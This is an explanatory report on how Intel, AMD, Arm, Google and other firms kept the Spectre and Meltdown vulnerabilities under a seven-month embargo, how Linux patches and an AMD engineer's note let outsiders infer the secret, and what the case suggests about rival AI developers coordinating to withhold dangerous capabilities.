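# Multi-vendor embargoes on hardware vulnerabilities: Spectre, Meltdown and what they imply for AI developers

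## What an embargo is and why Spectre and Meltdown needed one

In computer security, an embargo is an agreement among those who know of a vulnerability (a weakness that an attacker could use) to keep it secret until a set date, so that they can prepare a defence before attackers learn of it. Spectre and Meltdown are two vulnerabilities in computer processors. Starting in mid-2017, Intel, AMD, Arm, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and other firms kept them secret for about seven months, but they became public six days before the agreed date. Several of these firms are direct rivals, and any of them could have ended the embargo by publishing, so the case bears on whether competitors can keep a joint decision to withhold something dangerous.

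A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a new AI model, such as skill at breaking into computers, can decide on a hold, which means that it does not release the capability or restricts who may use it. A hold by one developer achieves little if a rival releases a similar model soon afterwards, so people who study AI developers ask whether rivals could coordinate a hold. The 2017 embargo is a documented case of rivals doing something similar, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which took part in it, now develop AI models. The lessons from chips might carry over, since Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told a US Senate committee that success in such cases depends more on human communication and organisation than on technical details. Unlike an embargo, however, a hold may have no end date and no repair to wait for, which weakens the parallel.

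### Disclosure models and what an embargo adds

Whoever finds a flaw in a product has to decide whom to tell. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the group at Carnegie Mellon University where Manion worked, has handled vulnerability reports for about three decades. Its *Disclosure Choices* describes options ranging from full disclosure to permanent secrecy. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, typically with working attack code, and sometimes gives the vendor no warning. Defenders of full disclosure argue that it lets customers protect themselves and press the vendor to act, and lets other researchers check the finding. A non-disclosure agreement sometimes enforces permanent secrecy. Vendors may prefer secrecy because it protects trade secrets and spares them bad press, and some finders hope that attackers will never discover the flaw on their own. Between these extremes,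 a vendor may inform only its customers, or a finder may publish enough for users to protect themselves while withholding the technical details.

Immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy both have drawbacks. At the 2018 meeting recorded in the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*, Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, explained that attackers can use a flaw that becomes public before a fix exists, and that governments or others can turn a flaw that never becomes public into a weapon. Permanent secrecy is also hard to evaluate, since nobody can collect data on vulnerabilities that stay hidden. It hinders repair as well. CERT/CC warns that users are far less likely to install a fix when the vendor does not mention the vulnerability behind it.

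Most of the industry has adopted a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and plans from the start to publish once a fix exists or a deadline passes.

CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* describes an embargo as an "informal agreement among peer CVD case Participants" (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure) not to publish information about the vulnerability, including exploits for it, until some future time. All restrictions end on the expiry date. Because the participants are peers, none of them can impose terms on the others. CERT/CC recommends that they decide by consensus and allows them to bring in a coordinator, a neutral third party, if they cannot agree. Others can join later if they accept the existing terms. Under CERT/CC's *Negotiating Embargoes*, participants must not enter a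 new embargo once the public knows of the vulnerability or can obtain an exploit for it.

An embargo is hard to enforce. If a vulnerability becomes public early, CERT/CC regards the embargo as moot and advises against punishing the suspected leaker, though it notes that vendors may choose with whom they cooperate in future. Exclusion from the next case is therefore almost the only sanction. This exposes an embargo to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning actors decides for all of them. CERT/CC's *Early Termination* gives three main causes of a premature end: finders elsewhere who do not cooperate, leaks among parties who do, and adversaries who discover and use the flaw themselves. Two of these lie outside the agreement, so the secret can get out even if every participant keeps it. According to CERT/CC, the chance of failure grows with the scale and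 duration of the embargo, and Spectre and Meltdown needed one that was both large and long.

### The five phases

Manion's testimony divides coordinated disclosure into five phases. In discovery, someone finds the vulnerability. In reporting, the finder reports it to the vendor or a coordinator. Horn (2018) recounts that the first report of Spectre went to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Jann Horn worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, including in other companies' products.

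In the next step, validation and triage, the vendor checks that the flaw is real, estimates its impact and ranks it against other work. For processors, this step depends heavily on the manufacturer because outsiders do not have the full designs. Horn cautioned that much of his account of processor internals was speculation based on observed behaviour, and he expected the chip makers to be the authority on countermeasures.

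In the fourth phase, remediation, the parties develop and test updates and plan the announcement. This phase is usually the reason for an embargo, because the parties know of a weakness that users cannot yet defend against. In the fifth phase, public awareness, vendors and finders publish their advisories along with the updates. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a later web edition of CERT/CC's guidance, adds deployment as a sixth phase, because an update protects only the users who install it.

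Manion considered this process "largely a solved problem" when it involved one finder and one vendor. But he called multi-party disclosure, in which several vendors must act on the same flaw, unsolved.

### The two flaws

Both flaws arise from techniques that make processors fast. Paul Kocher, one of the discoverers of Spectre, explained at the National Academies workshop that fetching data from a computer's main memory takes a processor several hundred clock cycles. Processors therefore keep recently or frequently used data in a cache, a small store that can be 100 or more times faster to access.

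Speculative execution saves time in another way. A program often reaches a fork where the next instruction depends on a result that has not yet arrived. A modern processor predicts which way the program will go and starts on that work while the result is pending. This saves time if the prediction is right. Otherwise, the processor discards the work and takes the correct path. The program gets the right answer in either case, so for years most programmers could ignore speculative execution.

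But the clean-up is incomplete. Work the processor abandons may already have loaded data into the cache, and the data stay there. The processor can read cached data faster than data in main memory, so an attacker who measures access times can infer what the abandoned work touched, and from that the contents of memory the attacker has no permission to read. Security researchers call such an indirect leak a side channel.

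Spectre exploits a processor's wrong guesses about which branch a program will take, and can expose one program's data to another. Meltdown exploits a related technique, out-of-order execution, in which a processor runs instructions in whatever order keeps it busiest. On vulnerable chips, instructions that use forbidden data can run before the processor blocks access to it. An ordinary program can then read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018) rates a successful Meltdown attack as easy, because nearly the same code works everywhere, and a Spectre attack as hard, because the attacker must tailor it to the victim's software. Researchers had demonstrated Meltdown on Intel chips, and other makers' chips were possibly affected, while Spectre affected chips across the industry.

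The original disclosure covered three variants. Each has an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known flaws.

| Variant | Identifier | Flaw | Main software-side mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, bounds check bypass | CVE-2017-5753 | Spectre | Changes to compilers and web browsers |
| 2, branch target injection | CVE-2017-5715 | Spectre | Restrictions on speculation, which also need new microcode |
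| 3, rogue data cache load | CVE-2017-5754 | Meltdown | Stricter separation of kernel memory from user programs |

Attackers could potentially steal passwords, encryption keys and private documents. An attacker first has to run code on the target machine, so the most exposed systems were cloud services, where strangers share a processor, and to a lesser degree web browsers, which run code from the sites their users visit. Schneider pointed out that many other vulnerabilities are easier to exploit in practice, and Manion thought public attention had arguably exceeded the actual risk. The companies were withholding details of serious and extremely widespread flaws, which could be used to steal data but were not catastrophic in themselves.

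### Why no single firm could fix them

A typical vulnerability is a mistake in one company's product, and that company fixes it. With Spectre and Meltdown, the processors were doing what their designers intended. In statements included in Horn's post, Intel denied that its chips were working outside their specification, and Arm acknowledged that the speculation feature leaked information "despite working as intended". Kocher agreed that Spectre was not an ordinary bug and said the problem was in the design itself.

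The available remedies were mitigations, which reduce the risk without removing the cause, and they involved several layers of the computer. Chip makers could alter microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor. Operating-system developers had to separate kernel memory from user programs, which dealt with Meltdown but gave no additional protection against Spectre. Virtualisation software, which divides one physical machine among several customers, also needed changes because it is closely tied to the processor. Browser makers had to make it harder for a web page to exploit variant 1. Cloud companies then had to install these changes on very large numbers of shared machines.

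These pieces also depended on one another. The software mitigation for variant 2 did not work without new microcode, so neither a chip maker nor an operating-system vendor could complete it alone. Changes at one layer could also break another. Some of Microsoft's Windows updates stopped certain AMD machines from starting, and others conflicted with antivirus products. To catch such conflicts before release, companies had to test together, which meant telling one another about the flaws while they were still secret. CERT/CC's public note on the flaws eventually listed 46 vendors. It marked 36 as affected, three as unaffected and seven as unknown.

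Even a perfect joint effort would have left much of the problem unsolved. Manion expected that fully fixing most of the vulnerabilities would require newly designed processors. Kocher estimated that manufacturers might keep producing vulnerable designs for up to 30 years, because embedded equipment uses older chips long after laptops have moved past them. No group of companies could keep a secret for that long. The embargo could only give them time to prepare mitigations, and the participants knew that nearly every computer in use would still have the underlying weakness on the day of publication.

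### Who learns of the flaw, and in what order

Each additional party makes a leak more likely, so coordinators try to stagger notification. Manion described three tiers. His account partly describes good practice and is not a reliable record of who was told what in 2017, because CERT/CC had no role in the coordination before the flaws became public.

Originating vendors, the makers of the flawed component, come first because others often cannot act until the originator has produced a patch, as CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* notes. For Spectre and Meltdown, the originating vendors were Intel, AMD and Arm. Downstream vendors, whose products contain or depend on the component, come next; Manion named Microsoft, Google and Apple. The last tier, which most cases do not need, consists of major service providers and operators of critical infrastructure. Here he named the cloud businesses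 of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some companies had more than one role. Google, whose researcher had reported the flaws, was finder, downstream vendor and cloud operator.

How much the parties need one another depends on the shape of the supply chain. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes two kinds. In a vertical supply chain, one vendor creates the fix and many others build it into their products. The fix for a flaw in a software library used by Android phones, for example, may have to pass from the library's developer to Google, then to the phone manufacturer and the network carrier, and each step makes it less likely that the phone's owner gets the fix promptly. In a horizontal supply chain, several independent products have the same weakness, and each vendor has to create its own fix. Flaws in a network protocol are the usual example. CERT/CC still counts a set of 2002 vulnerabilities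 in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, among the most complex cases it has coordinated.

Spectre and Meltdown required both horizontal and vertical coordination. Intel, AMD and Arm each had to work on their own processors, and many other companies depended on the results. A chip maker has some leverage over its customers, because they need information that only it can supply. It has no such leverage over a rival, which can publish without its permission. The rival's reasons for waiting are its own unfinished work, the safety of users and its reputation in the next case.

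Those reasons weaken at different times for different firms. Manion observed that some vendor is almost inevitably ready to release while others are still catching up. He added that an originating vendor usually wants to announce its patch as soon as it has one, even though this can put users of downstream products at greater risk. Coordinators may therefore tell a vendor nothing until shortly before publication if its disclosure policy does not fit the embargo or they do not trust it to cooperate. That vendor's customers then start their repairs later than everyone else's. Manion thought this may have played a part in the handling of Spectre and Meltdown.

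## How the 2017 embargo was set up and kept

Manion described the order of notification as an outsider, but the firms that kept the embargo have given their own accounts. On 24 January 2018, three weeks after the flaws became public, the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft nine questions, including who had proposed the embargo and why. Intel answered on 31 January, and the committee released all seven replies on 22 February, according to SC Magazine.

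These replies are the main record of the months from June to December 2017. The companies wrote them under political pressure, and each had good reason to present its conduct as ordinary practice. Intel, which drew the most criticism, declined an invitation to testify at the July 2018 Senate hearing, according to CyberScoop, so senators could not question it there.

The companies' accounts deserve more trust where firms with different interests agree. They agree that the process began in June, that the deadline came from Project Zero and that the final date was 9 January 2018. The companies do not seem to have coordinated their accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*, the software companies in effect blamed the chip makers. The accounts are much weaker on who knew what, and when. In letters of 15 February 2018, the Senate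 Commerce Committee (2018) told several companies that this was still "far from clear".

### The finder's deadline

Project Zero gave Intel, AMD and Arm a deadline when it reported the vulnerabilities to them on 1 June 2017. Intel (2018) told the House committee that the team normally gives vendors 90 days to develop mitigations and then publishes. That period would have ended on 30 August. The date finally set was 9 January 2018, 222 days after the report, or almost two and a half times the usual allowance.

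Accounts of the decision to extend the embargo differ slightly. Intel wrote that Project Zero extended it after consulting the companies developing mitigations. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, a summary of all seven replies, also attributes the embargo to Project Zero and gives the complexity of the flaws and their mitigations as the reason for the extra time. Tom's Hardware described a joint agreement between Google and the companies. According to AppleInsider's *Intel failed to disclose Meltdown and Spectre to government*, AMD said the embargo was extended twice, first to 3 January and then to 9 January. None of these accounts gives the day Project Zero granted either extension.

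If the companies had disagreed, the outcome would have depended on whether Google decided after consulting the others or they all decided together. In CERT/CC's model, peers settle the terms of an embargo by consensus. Here the finder, Project Zero, had already announced that it would publish, so without an agreement the flaws would have become public at the end of August. A company that wanted more time had to persuade Project Zero and could not get it simply by working slowly. Intel's letter mentions no dispute over the date.

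Google told the committee that it acted as a neutral party that finds flaws and notifies the companies responsible. According to Tom's Hardware, Google treated the 90 days as a policy that vendors could choose whether to follow. It left each vendor to decide whom else to tell and did not assess the risks from other companies' vulnerabilities. So Google controlled the date, but nobody was in charge of the full list of who was told.

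The claim of neutrality is questionable because Google was also a downstream vendor and competed with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. Neither Intel's letter nor the summaries by SecurityWeek and Tom's Hardware state when Google's product teams learned of the flaws. If they learned in June, Google had a head start over any cloud company that had to wait for a chip maker to inform it.

### The core group and the customers

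Intel analysed the reported flaws in June and July 2017 and confirmed that they were real. A "core group of industry participants" then worked for months on mitigations, though Intel did not name the members.

Other accounts name some of the companies that were notified but conflict on who told them. Horn recalled reporting the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm. The House committee believed that Project Zero had informed a handful of large affected firms in June, according to AppleInsider's *Congress questions Apple, others over decision to keep Meltdown and Spectre details*. PubKGroup, a trade digest, instead reported that Intel notified Google, Microsoft, Apple, Arm and AMD. That cannot be right about Google, whose own team had reported the flaws to Intel, and Horn's account contradicts it on Arm and AMD. Kocher told the National Academies workshop that he had notified Microsoft, Intel and other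 manufacturers himself. Microsoft may therefore have heard of the flaws from several sources.

Once the core group had developed the mitigations far enough, Intel informed certain customers, including computer manufacturers and cloud providers, so that they could test the mitigations and prepare to install them. Intel mostly sells components, so it depends on the companies that build and run complete systems to get updates to users. It gave customers only the information they needed to put the mitigations in place. A leak from a customer would then reveal less, but the customer would also find it harder to judge its own risk.

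Customers received the information under an agreement to keep it confidential until 9 January 2018. This duty ended on the planned publication date, so all the companies could announce their updates together and none had to stay silent while a competitor spoke. A confidentiality agreement is also stronger than an informal embargo among peers, because a customer that breaks it risks a legal claim and damages its relationship with a major supplier. Intel did not tell the committee what penalties its agreements contained.

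Intel gave no date for this wider round either, but it wrote that it had imposed the 9 January term in view of Project Zero's timetable. If AMD is right that the deadline was 3 January for a while, Intel may have approached these customers only after the second extension, or it may have simplified the sequence in its letter.

Intel defended keeping the circle small by arguing that telling more technology companies would probably not have produced mitigations sooner and would have made a leak more likely. This argument is persuasive for companies that could not have helped with the repair, but less so for those that would have to install and test the updates on their own machines, because early notice would have given them time to prepare. PubKGroup reported that Intel's less privileged business partners learned of the flaws when the public did.

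The three chip designers also differed in how they treated their customers. Joyce Kim, Arm's chief marketing officer, testified that Arm had told some customers within 10 days of learning about the flaws, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Arm probably moved quickly because it licenses designs rather than manufacturing chips and, as it told the House committee, could not repair its customers' products itself. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, AMD accepted Google's deadlines and disclosed the flaws to nobody. It is hard to see how AMD could have tested mitigations with operating system makers if this were literally true, so it may have meant only that it told nobody outside the group already working on the flaws.

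Kocher remembered the process as much less orderly than it appears in Intel's letter. He had followed standard practice and helped set up the embargo, but he described miscommunication, anxiety and competing interests among companies, researchers and the press. He said some companies received regular information while others received none, and each company had its own way of notifying customers. Software developers struggled, he said, because they lacked information on proprietary chip designs, and the rush left little time to test the first microcode changes. As a discoverer of Spectre he was a participant too, but he had no processor sales to protect and spoke nine months after publication, so his account is a useful check on the companies' letters.

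Signs of the work were visible by the end of the year. Apple began introducing mitigations for Mac computers in December, according to AppleInsider. Manion noted that information about the flaws had begun to appear in public in November, when developers were already changing the Linux kernel's public code. Intel told the committee that significant mitigations were in place by the time the secret came out, and that it had seen no sign of anyone using the flaws in an attack. The lack of any sign is reassuring only if a victim could have noticed such an attack, and the Senate Commerce Committee asked the companies in February whether one could.

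### Researchers who found the flaws on their own

While the companies worked, other researchers independently discovered the same flaws. These researchers had made no promise to Project Zero or any vendor, and if any of them had published, the embargo would have ended.

The best-documented case is that of Michael Schwarz, Daniel Gruss, Moritz Lipp and Stefan Mangard at Graz University of Technology in Austria. According to the opening of an article in The Verge, reproduced in Adafruit's *Keeping Spectre Secret*, they finished a working exploit on Sunday 3 December 2017 and emailed Intel immediately. Intel took nine days to respond. Someone at the company then told Schwarz that Intel already knew of the problem and was trying to fix it. Intel thanked him, told him the finding was top secret and gave him the exact day it could be made public.

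During those nine days, the Graz researchers had a working attack, no agreement with anyone and no evidence that Intel was doing anything about it. They did not know about the embargo, but they still held off publishing because they followed the wider practice of coordinated disclosure. Intel could therefore bring them into the embargo just by explaining it and naming a date, and the account mentions no contract.

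The Graz team also had a fairly short wait. When Intel called, the planned publication was four weeks away. If the team had given Intel the 90 days that Project Zero allows, counted from 3 December, it would have waited until early March. A finder who had reported in July would have faced a delay of about six months and might have been harder to persuade.

Researchers who wait also risk losing credit to someone who publishes first. In this case the finders shared the credit. The Senate Commerce Committee's citations list the same ten authors for the Spectre and Meltdown papers, both dated 3 January 2018, including Kocher and all four Graz researchers. Kocher said he had worked with other researchers to define the variants, so potential rivals had become collaborators before publication. Joint credit probably made the wait easier to accept, although neither Kocher nor the account of the Graz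 team gives it as a reason.

Less is known about Cyberus Technology, a German security company. The Senate committee listed it among the institutions whose researchers had discovered the vulnerabilities and cited an article on Meltdown by Jacek Galowicz of Cyberus. The article is dated 3 January, the day of disclosure, which suggests Cyberus waited with the others. The committee's letters do not record when Cyberus made its discovery, whom it told or what terms it accepted.

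These cases show that the norm of private reporting was strong among professional security researchers, but they are a biased sample. Researchers who report a flaw leave emails and papers behind, while someone who finds one and sells it to a government or a criminal group has good reason to leave no trace. Each new finder also weakened the companies' control, because the secret now depended on people they had not chosen to tell. Formal models of how often such rediscovery happens are discussed later.

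The table lists the private notifications these accounts describe. It is least complete for the customers, whom neither Intel nor Arm identified in these accounts.

| Who learned of the flaws | When | From whom | Duty of confidence | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June 2017 | Project Zero | Publication deadline of 90 days, later 3 January and then 9 January 2018 | Horn; Intel; AMD, through AppleInsider |
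| A handful of large affected firms | June 2017 | Project Zero | Agreement to an embargo | House committee, through AppleInsider |
| Some Arm customers | Within 10 days of Arm's learning | Arm | Not stated | Nextgov |
| Microsoft, Intel and other manufacturers | No date given | Kocher | Standard disclosure practice, then the common embargo | National Academies |
| Some Intel customers, including computer makers and cloud providers | After the core group had developed mitigations; no date given | Intel | Agreement to keep the information confidential until 9 January 2018 | Intel |
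| Lenovo and Alibaba | Before the US government; no date given | Intel | Not stated | PubKGroup |
| The Graz team, which already had an exploit | 12 December 2017 | Intel | Instruction to keep the secret until a set day | Adafruit |

The Senate committee, citing a January 2018 newspaper report, wrote that a handful of Chinese customers had received early notice, but Intel's letter did not name Lenovo or Alibaba.

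### Business during the embargo

The embargo restricted what the companies could say about the flaws, but they kept selling products that contained them. Intel launched Coffee Lake, its eighth generation of Core desktop processors, on 25 September 2017 and put it on sale on 5 October. TechPowerUp's *Intel Released "Coffee Lake" Knowing it Was Vulnerable to Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) pointed out that Intel had known of the vulnerabilities well before the launch. By Intel's own account, it had confirmed them in June and July. Coffee Lake had essentially the same internal design as the two generations before it, so Intel's engineers had little reason to think it was unaffected. Buyers that autumn could not know that the processor would soon need mitigations, some of which would slow it down.

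Intel did not discuss the Coffee Lake launch in its letter, and none of the committee's nine questions was about it. Intel had a reasonable defence for going ahead, because it had no corrected design to sell instead and promised hardware changes only for later in 2018. Cancelling a major launch without explanation would also have invited the kind of speculation that ends embargoes. But the launch was worth a great deal to Intel, and outsiders cannot tell how much of its silence protected users rather than sales. TechPowerUp quoted a security researcher's view that the timing could increase Intel's liability if Coffee Lake customers sued. If so, Intel also had a legal interest in how the committee understood those months.

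Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold shares during the embargo. TechPowerUp valued the stock and options he sold at $22 million and noted that neither investors nor the US Securities and Exchange Commission knew of the flaws at the time. When the sale attracted attention in January 2018, Intel said it was unrelated to the vulnerabilities and followed a prearranged plan. Such a plan answers the suspicion that he traded on inside information only if he adopted it before he learned of the flaws, and TechPowerUp gives neither date. The timing shows a conflict of interest but does not establish that he sold because of what he knew.

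Early notice also benefited the firms that received it, in both security and business. A cloud provider inside the embargo could test updates and plan their installation before its customers had heard of the problem. A provider outside it had to start on the day of publication, when customers were already asking what it intended to do. Being excluded from the next embargo would therefore have hurt a firm.

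Keeping quiet in 2017 therefore required little commercial sacrifice. The participants withheld a description of the flaws while they continued to sell the affected processors, computers and cloud services. An AI developer that agrees to withhold a capability gives up some or all of the revenue from it. The chip makers' silence is weak evidence that competing AI developers would accept that loss for seven months.

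## How the embargo ended six days early

The companies could not hide all of the repairs for the flaws, because Linux, which runs most cloud servers, is open-source and its developers post their changes on public mailing lists. Over about nine weeks, outsiders noticed that some of these changes were oddly urgent and worked out roughly why. On 3 January 2018, one of them showed that he had a working attack, and Intel and Google disclosed the flaws later that day.

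An embargo can end early in four ways: someone inside it leaks the secret, outsiders infer it from visible preparations, another researcher independently finds and publishes the flaw, or a member publishes before the agreed date. This embargo ended early mainly because outsiders inferred the secret, although a note from an AMD engineer made that much easier.

### Repairs in public view

On 31 October 2017 Dave Hansen, an engineer at Intel, posted 23 Linux patches called KAISER. At the time, Linux kept the kernel's memory in the same address map as each running program and used permission settings to stop the program from reading it. KAISER took most of the kernel out of that map. Hansen (2017), in *[PATCH 00/23] KAISER*, wrote that this would protect a defence called KASLR, which puts the kernel at a random place in memory so that attackers cannot easily find it. Researchers at Graz had proposed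 KAISER for this purpose in June.

The explanation was true but left out Meltdown, and it fitted poorly with the size of the slowdown. Hansen put the typical slowdown at about 5% and the worst he had seen at roughly 30%. In a test that repeated one quick request to the kernel, the rate fell from 5.2 million requests a second to 3.0 million, even with a processor feature that reduces the slowdown. On 16 November alkbyby (2017), a reader of LWN, a news site for Linux developers, objected in *KAISER* that guarding against attacks just "in case" did not justify "such a massive price". Another reader answered that people found serious holes in the kernel every month or so, and that attackers needed to know the memory layout to exploit them reliably. The reply was sensible, and in mid-November an outsider had no strong reason to reject the official account.

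The speed of the work was harder to explain. Jonathan Corbet, LWN's editor, had already remarked on its "rapid development" on 15 November 2017 (Corbet 2017, *KAISER*). By 4 December, when the thread *Kernel Page Table Isolation (was KAISER)* was posted, the series had grown to 60 patches, and developers were discussing which to adopt early. The thread's recipients included employees of Amazon, Arm, Red Hat and Oracle. Microsoft had also begun adding a similar change to test versions of Windows.

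The cloud companies gave away part of the timetable. On 14 December Amazon warned customers that reboots were coming on 5 January. Microsoft told customers of Azure, its cloud service, that maintenance would start on 9 January, the day the embargo was due to end. Finn reproduced that notice in *Azure Schedules Maintenance & Downtime For January 9th*. Neither company said what the work would fix, but anyone who compared the notices with the Linux patches could guess when the vulnerabilities would be made public.

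On 18 December Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, accepted the first batch of changes at a stage when he normally takes only important fixes. Two days later LWN's *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* said that developers would usually debate such a basic change for years. It concluded that the work had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline".

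So a careful outsider knew before Christmas that there was a serious secret about the barrier between programs and the kernel, and that a deadline was near. LWN still described the danger as a program learning where the kernel was in memory, whereas Meltdown let a program read the kernel's memory. Spectre stayed entirely hidden. The patches did not point to it because page-table isolation, as developers now called KAISER, does not protect against it.

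### Rediscovery with help from the clues

The Graz researchers were especially well placed to notice the activity, because the companies were rushing to adopt a patch the researchers had written, KAISER. According to Daily Herald's *Inside the semiconductor industry's meltdown*, they noticed in the autumn that engineers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft were working hard on KAISER and did not always say why. Daniel Gruss recalled that Amazon had found some operations took about 400% longer with the patch, yet still wanted every Linux user to adopt it. Accepting such a slowdown made no sense for the modest problem KAISER was meant to solve. The team suspected that a much bigger attack existed, which led it to develop the exploit it finished on 3 December. Gruss was among the recipients of the Linux thread the next day.

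In July Anders Fogh, a malware researcher, published a post describing his failed attempt to read kernel memory through speculative execution. Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer at Cyberus, discussed the post with friends over dinner in late November, went home and had the attack working by 2 a.m. Cyberus told Intel at about the same time as the Graz team did. According to the Daily Herald, Intel replied to both teams on 13 December, a day later than The Verge's account implies, and was at first reluctant to let them contribute.

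Gruber (2018) quotes a Wired report that Intel told the Graz team they were the fourth group to report this class of attack, counting Spectre, within a few months. Kocher called the overlap a crazy coincidence. Fogh explained it in cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018) by comparing processor research to mapping unexplored land. Academics record what they find, so researchers all see much the same edge of the map and follow the same paths.

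Nobody had told either team about the flaws, so both cases count as independent rediscovery, but they were not statistically independent. The Graz team was reacting to the companies' preparations, and Prescher was reacting to a public post that the companies could also read. The more visibly the members of an embargo prepare, the more likely they are to prompt capable people to look for the same flaw. The flaws stayed secret in this case because both teams agreed to wait.

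### The AMD engineer's note

Late on 26 December Tom Lendacky, an engineer at AMD, asked the Linux developers to leave page-table isolation off by default on AMD processors. The code assumed for the time being that every x86 processor, which includes Intel's and AMD's, was insecure, so it would have slowed AMD customers' machines to provide protection they did not need. Explaining the two-line change, Lendacky (2017), in *[PATCH] x86/cpu, x86/pti*, wrote that AMD chips do not allow memory references, "including speculative references", to reach more privileged data when the access would cause a fault.

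The note described a behavior that AMD's chips did not have, which strongly implied that Intel's did. In The Verge's account of how the embargo broke, Chris Williams of The Register, a technology news site, called the note "the trigger" and said nobody had mentioned speculative memory references until then. Readers could now connect the patches to Fogh's July post, which had described the same idea. They still did not know whether anyone had made the attack work, or that Spectre existed.

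Lendacky's message is the closest thing to an insider leak in the record. AMD had known of the flaws since June, and The Verge assumed that Lendacky knew too, although his message does not show whether he did. Nothing suggests that he meant to reveal the secret. He had an ordinary commercial reason to write, and a vaguer explanation might have been enough to get the same two-line change accepted.

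Hansen objected about three hours later in the thread under Lendacky's message. He called the problem "a rather wide class of issues" and did not want Linux to declare that one vendor would never be affected. His caution was reasonable, but readers could tell from his reply that the problem was broader than one bug. The maintainers accepted AMD's exemption on the morning of 3 January, a few hours before the companies published.

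As the note shows, when rivals agree to an embargo, a member whose product is less affected wants to tell its customers that, and doing so can expose what the others are hiding. AI developers holding back a capability would face a similar problem if one of them wanted to advertise that its model was safe.

### From rumour to proof

On 1 January a software developer writing as python sweetness collected the clues in a blog post, *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018). Some clues came from the attempt at concealment itself. He pointed out that someone had removed comments from the code and that the main documentation file was missing. He correctly inferred an embargoed hardware flaw that mattered to cloud companies. But the clues led him to the wrong mechanism. He guessed that the attack might be a new form of Rowhammer, which corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing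 nearby memory, and he did not mention speculative execution.

The Register got much closer the next day. Its article *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) used Lendacky's wording and Fogh's post to suggest that Intel chips speculatively ran instructions before checking whether the program had permission, which might let it read passwords and keys in kernel memory. The article warned of slowdowns of 5% to 30%. It presented the problem as Intel's, did not mention Spectre, and acknowledged that the specifics were unconfirmed.

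It also reported that the embargo would lift early in January, perhaps with Microsoft's monthly updates the following week. It did not explain how it knew. Someone may have leaked the schedule, but the reboot notices and Microsoft's regular update day pointed to the same week.

Williams defended publication by saying that the secret was already out and that people needed to know the coming patches were important. He argued that anyone clever enough to exploit the flaw could probably have worked it out without The Register. That was true of a few specialists, but the article turned scattered technical clues into an explanation that everyone else could follow. It also led reporters to email the researchers.

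The public proof came on the morning of 3 January, when a doctoral student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who used the name brainsmoke posted a screenshot of a program reading kernel memory. He had presented related work at a hacker conference in Leipzig on 28 December and had made no promise to the companies. According to The Verge, he used the rumours as a guide. The Register added the news to its article and reported that it had seen another exploit that leaked a tiny amount of kernel memory (update copied to a mailing list by m3griffi, 2018).

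CyberScoop's *Congress wants answers on embargo of Spectre and Meltdown information* later reported that researchers had tweeted proof-of-concept code. The Verge more precisely described a screenshot, which shows that an attack works without giving others the code, although brainsmoke also hinted at how he had used the cache. His rediscovery depended on inference and came about a week after Lendacky's note.

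Willison (2018), in *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months*, found it "pretty amazing" that the secret lasted until a week before the planned date, given how many people knew. The discretion was impressive, but seven months overstates how well the companies could hide their work, because for most of that time Linux users had nothing to notice. The public patches appeared on 31 October, and within 50 days LWN had recognised that they were being written to meet a deadline.

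### Whether Google broke the agreement

According to The Verge, after brainsmoke's proof spread, Google sent word that the embargo would lift at 2 p.m. Pacific time that day. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) acknowledged that the coordinated disclosure date had been 9 January. Google said it changed the date because "existing public reports and growing speculation" raised the risk of exploitation.

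Some observers called the early disclosure a breach. iTnews' *Critical chip flaw affects Intel, AMD and ARM* opened by saying that Project Zero's researchers had "broken an agreed embargo". Flashpoint's *Understanding the Meltdown and Spectre Vulnerabilities* (2018) said that Google, Intel and the Graz team had all broken it. Including the Graz team seems unfair, since The Verge reports that the team was determined not to speak before Google or Intel.

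Others thought the embargo had already mostly broken down. bit-tech's *Intel confirms Meltdown while Spectre hits everyone* (2018) attributed the early news to people who had analysed the Linux patches. Fortune (2018) reported that leaks had forced companies to move their plans up by a week. Even iTnews, later in the same article, wrote that rising speculation had forced Google to go public.

The order of events on 3 January complicates the charge against Google. Intel released its statement at noon Pacific time, two hours before the time Google had set. *Intel CPU design bug & security flaw* (Van Workum, 2018) linked to it at 12:29. Intel said in the statement that it and other vendors had planned to disclose the issue the following week, when more updates would be available. The Daily Herald cites one unnamed person who said Intel did not consult its partners about bringing the statement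 forward. Shortly before Intel's 2 p.m. conference call, AMD issued a statement saying its products were at little or no risk. If publishing before 9 January was a breach, Intel committed it first, though Google revealed far more technical detail.

Knowing what the members had agreed to do if the secret came out early would help to settle the dispute. CERT/CC's guidance treats an embargo as moot once the vulnerability is public, and under such a rule Google had no promise left to break about Meltdown. The messages of 3 January would also help, by showing whether Google asked the other members or simply told them, and whether it decided before or after it knew of Intel's statement. The Verge reported that word "came from Google", which suggests an announcement but does not rule out consultation.

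It is fairly clear from the public record that outsiders already knew nearly everything about Meltdown before the embargo ended. They had the mechanism, the fix and a working demonstration. They knew very little about Spectre, which no one had publicly demonstrated. The Register had not suspected that there was a separate flaw that also affected AMD and Arm.

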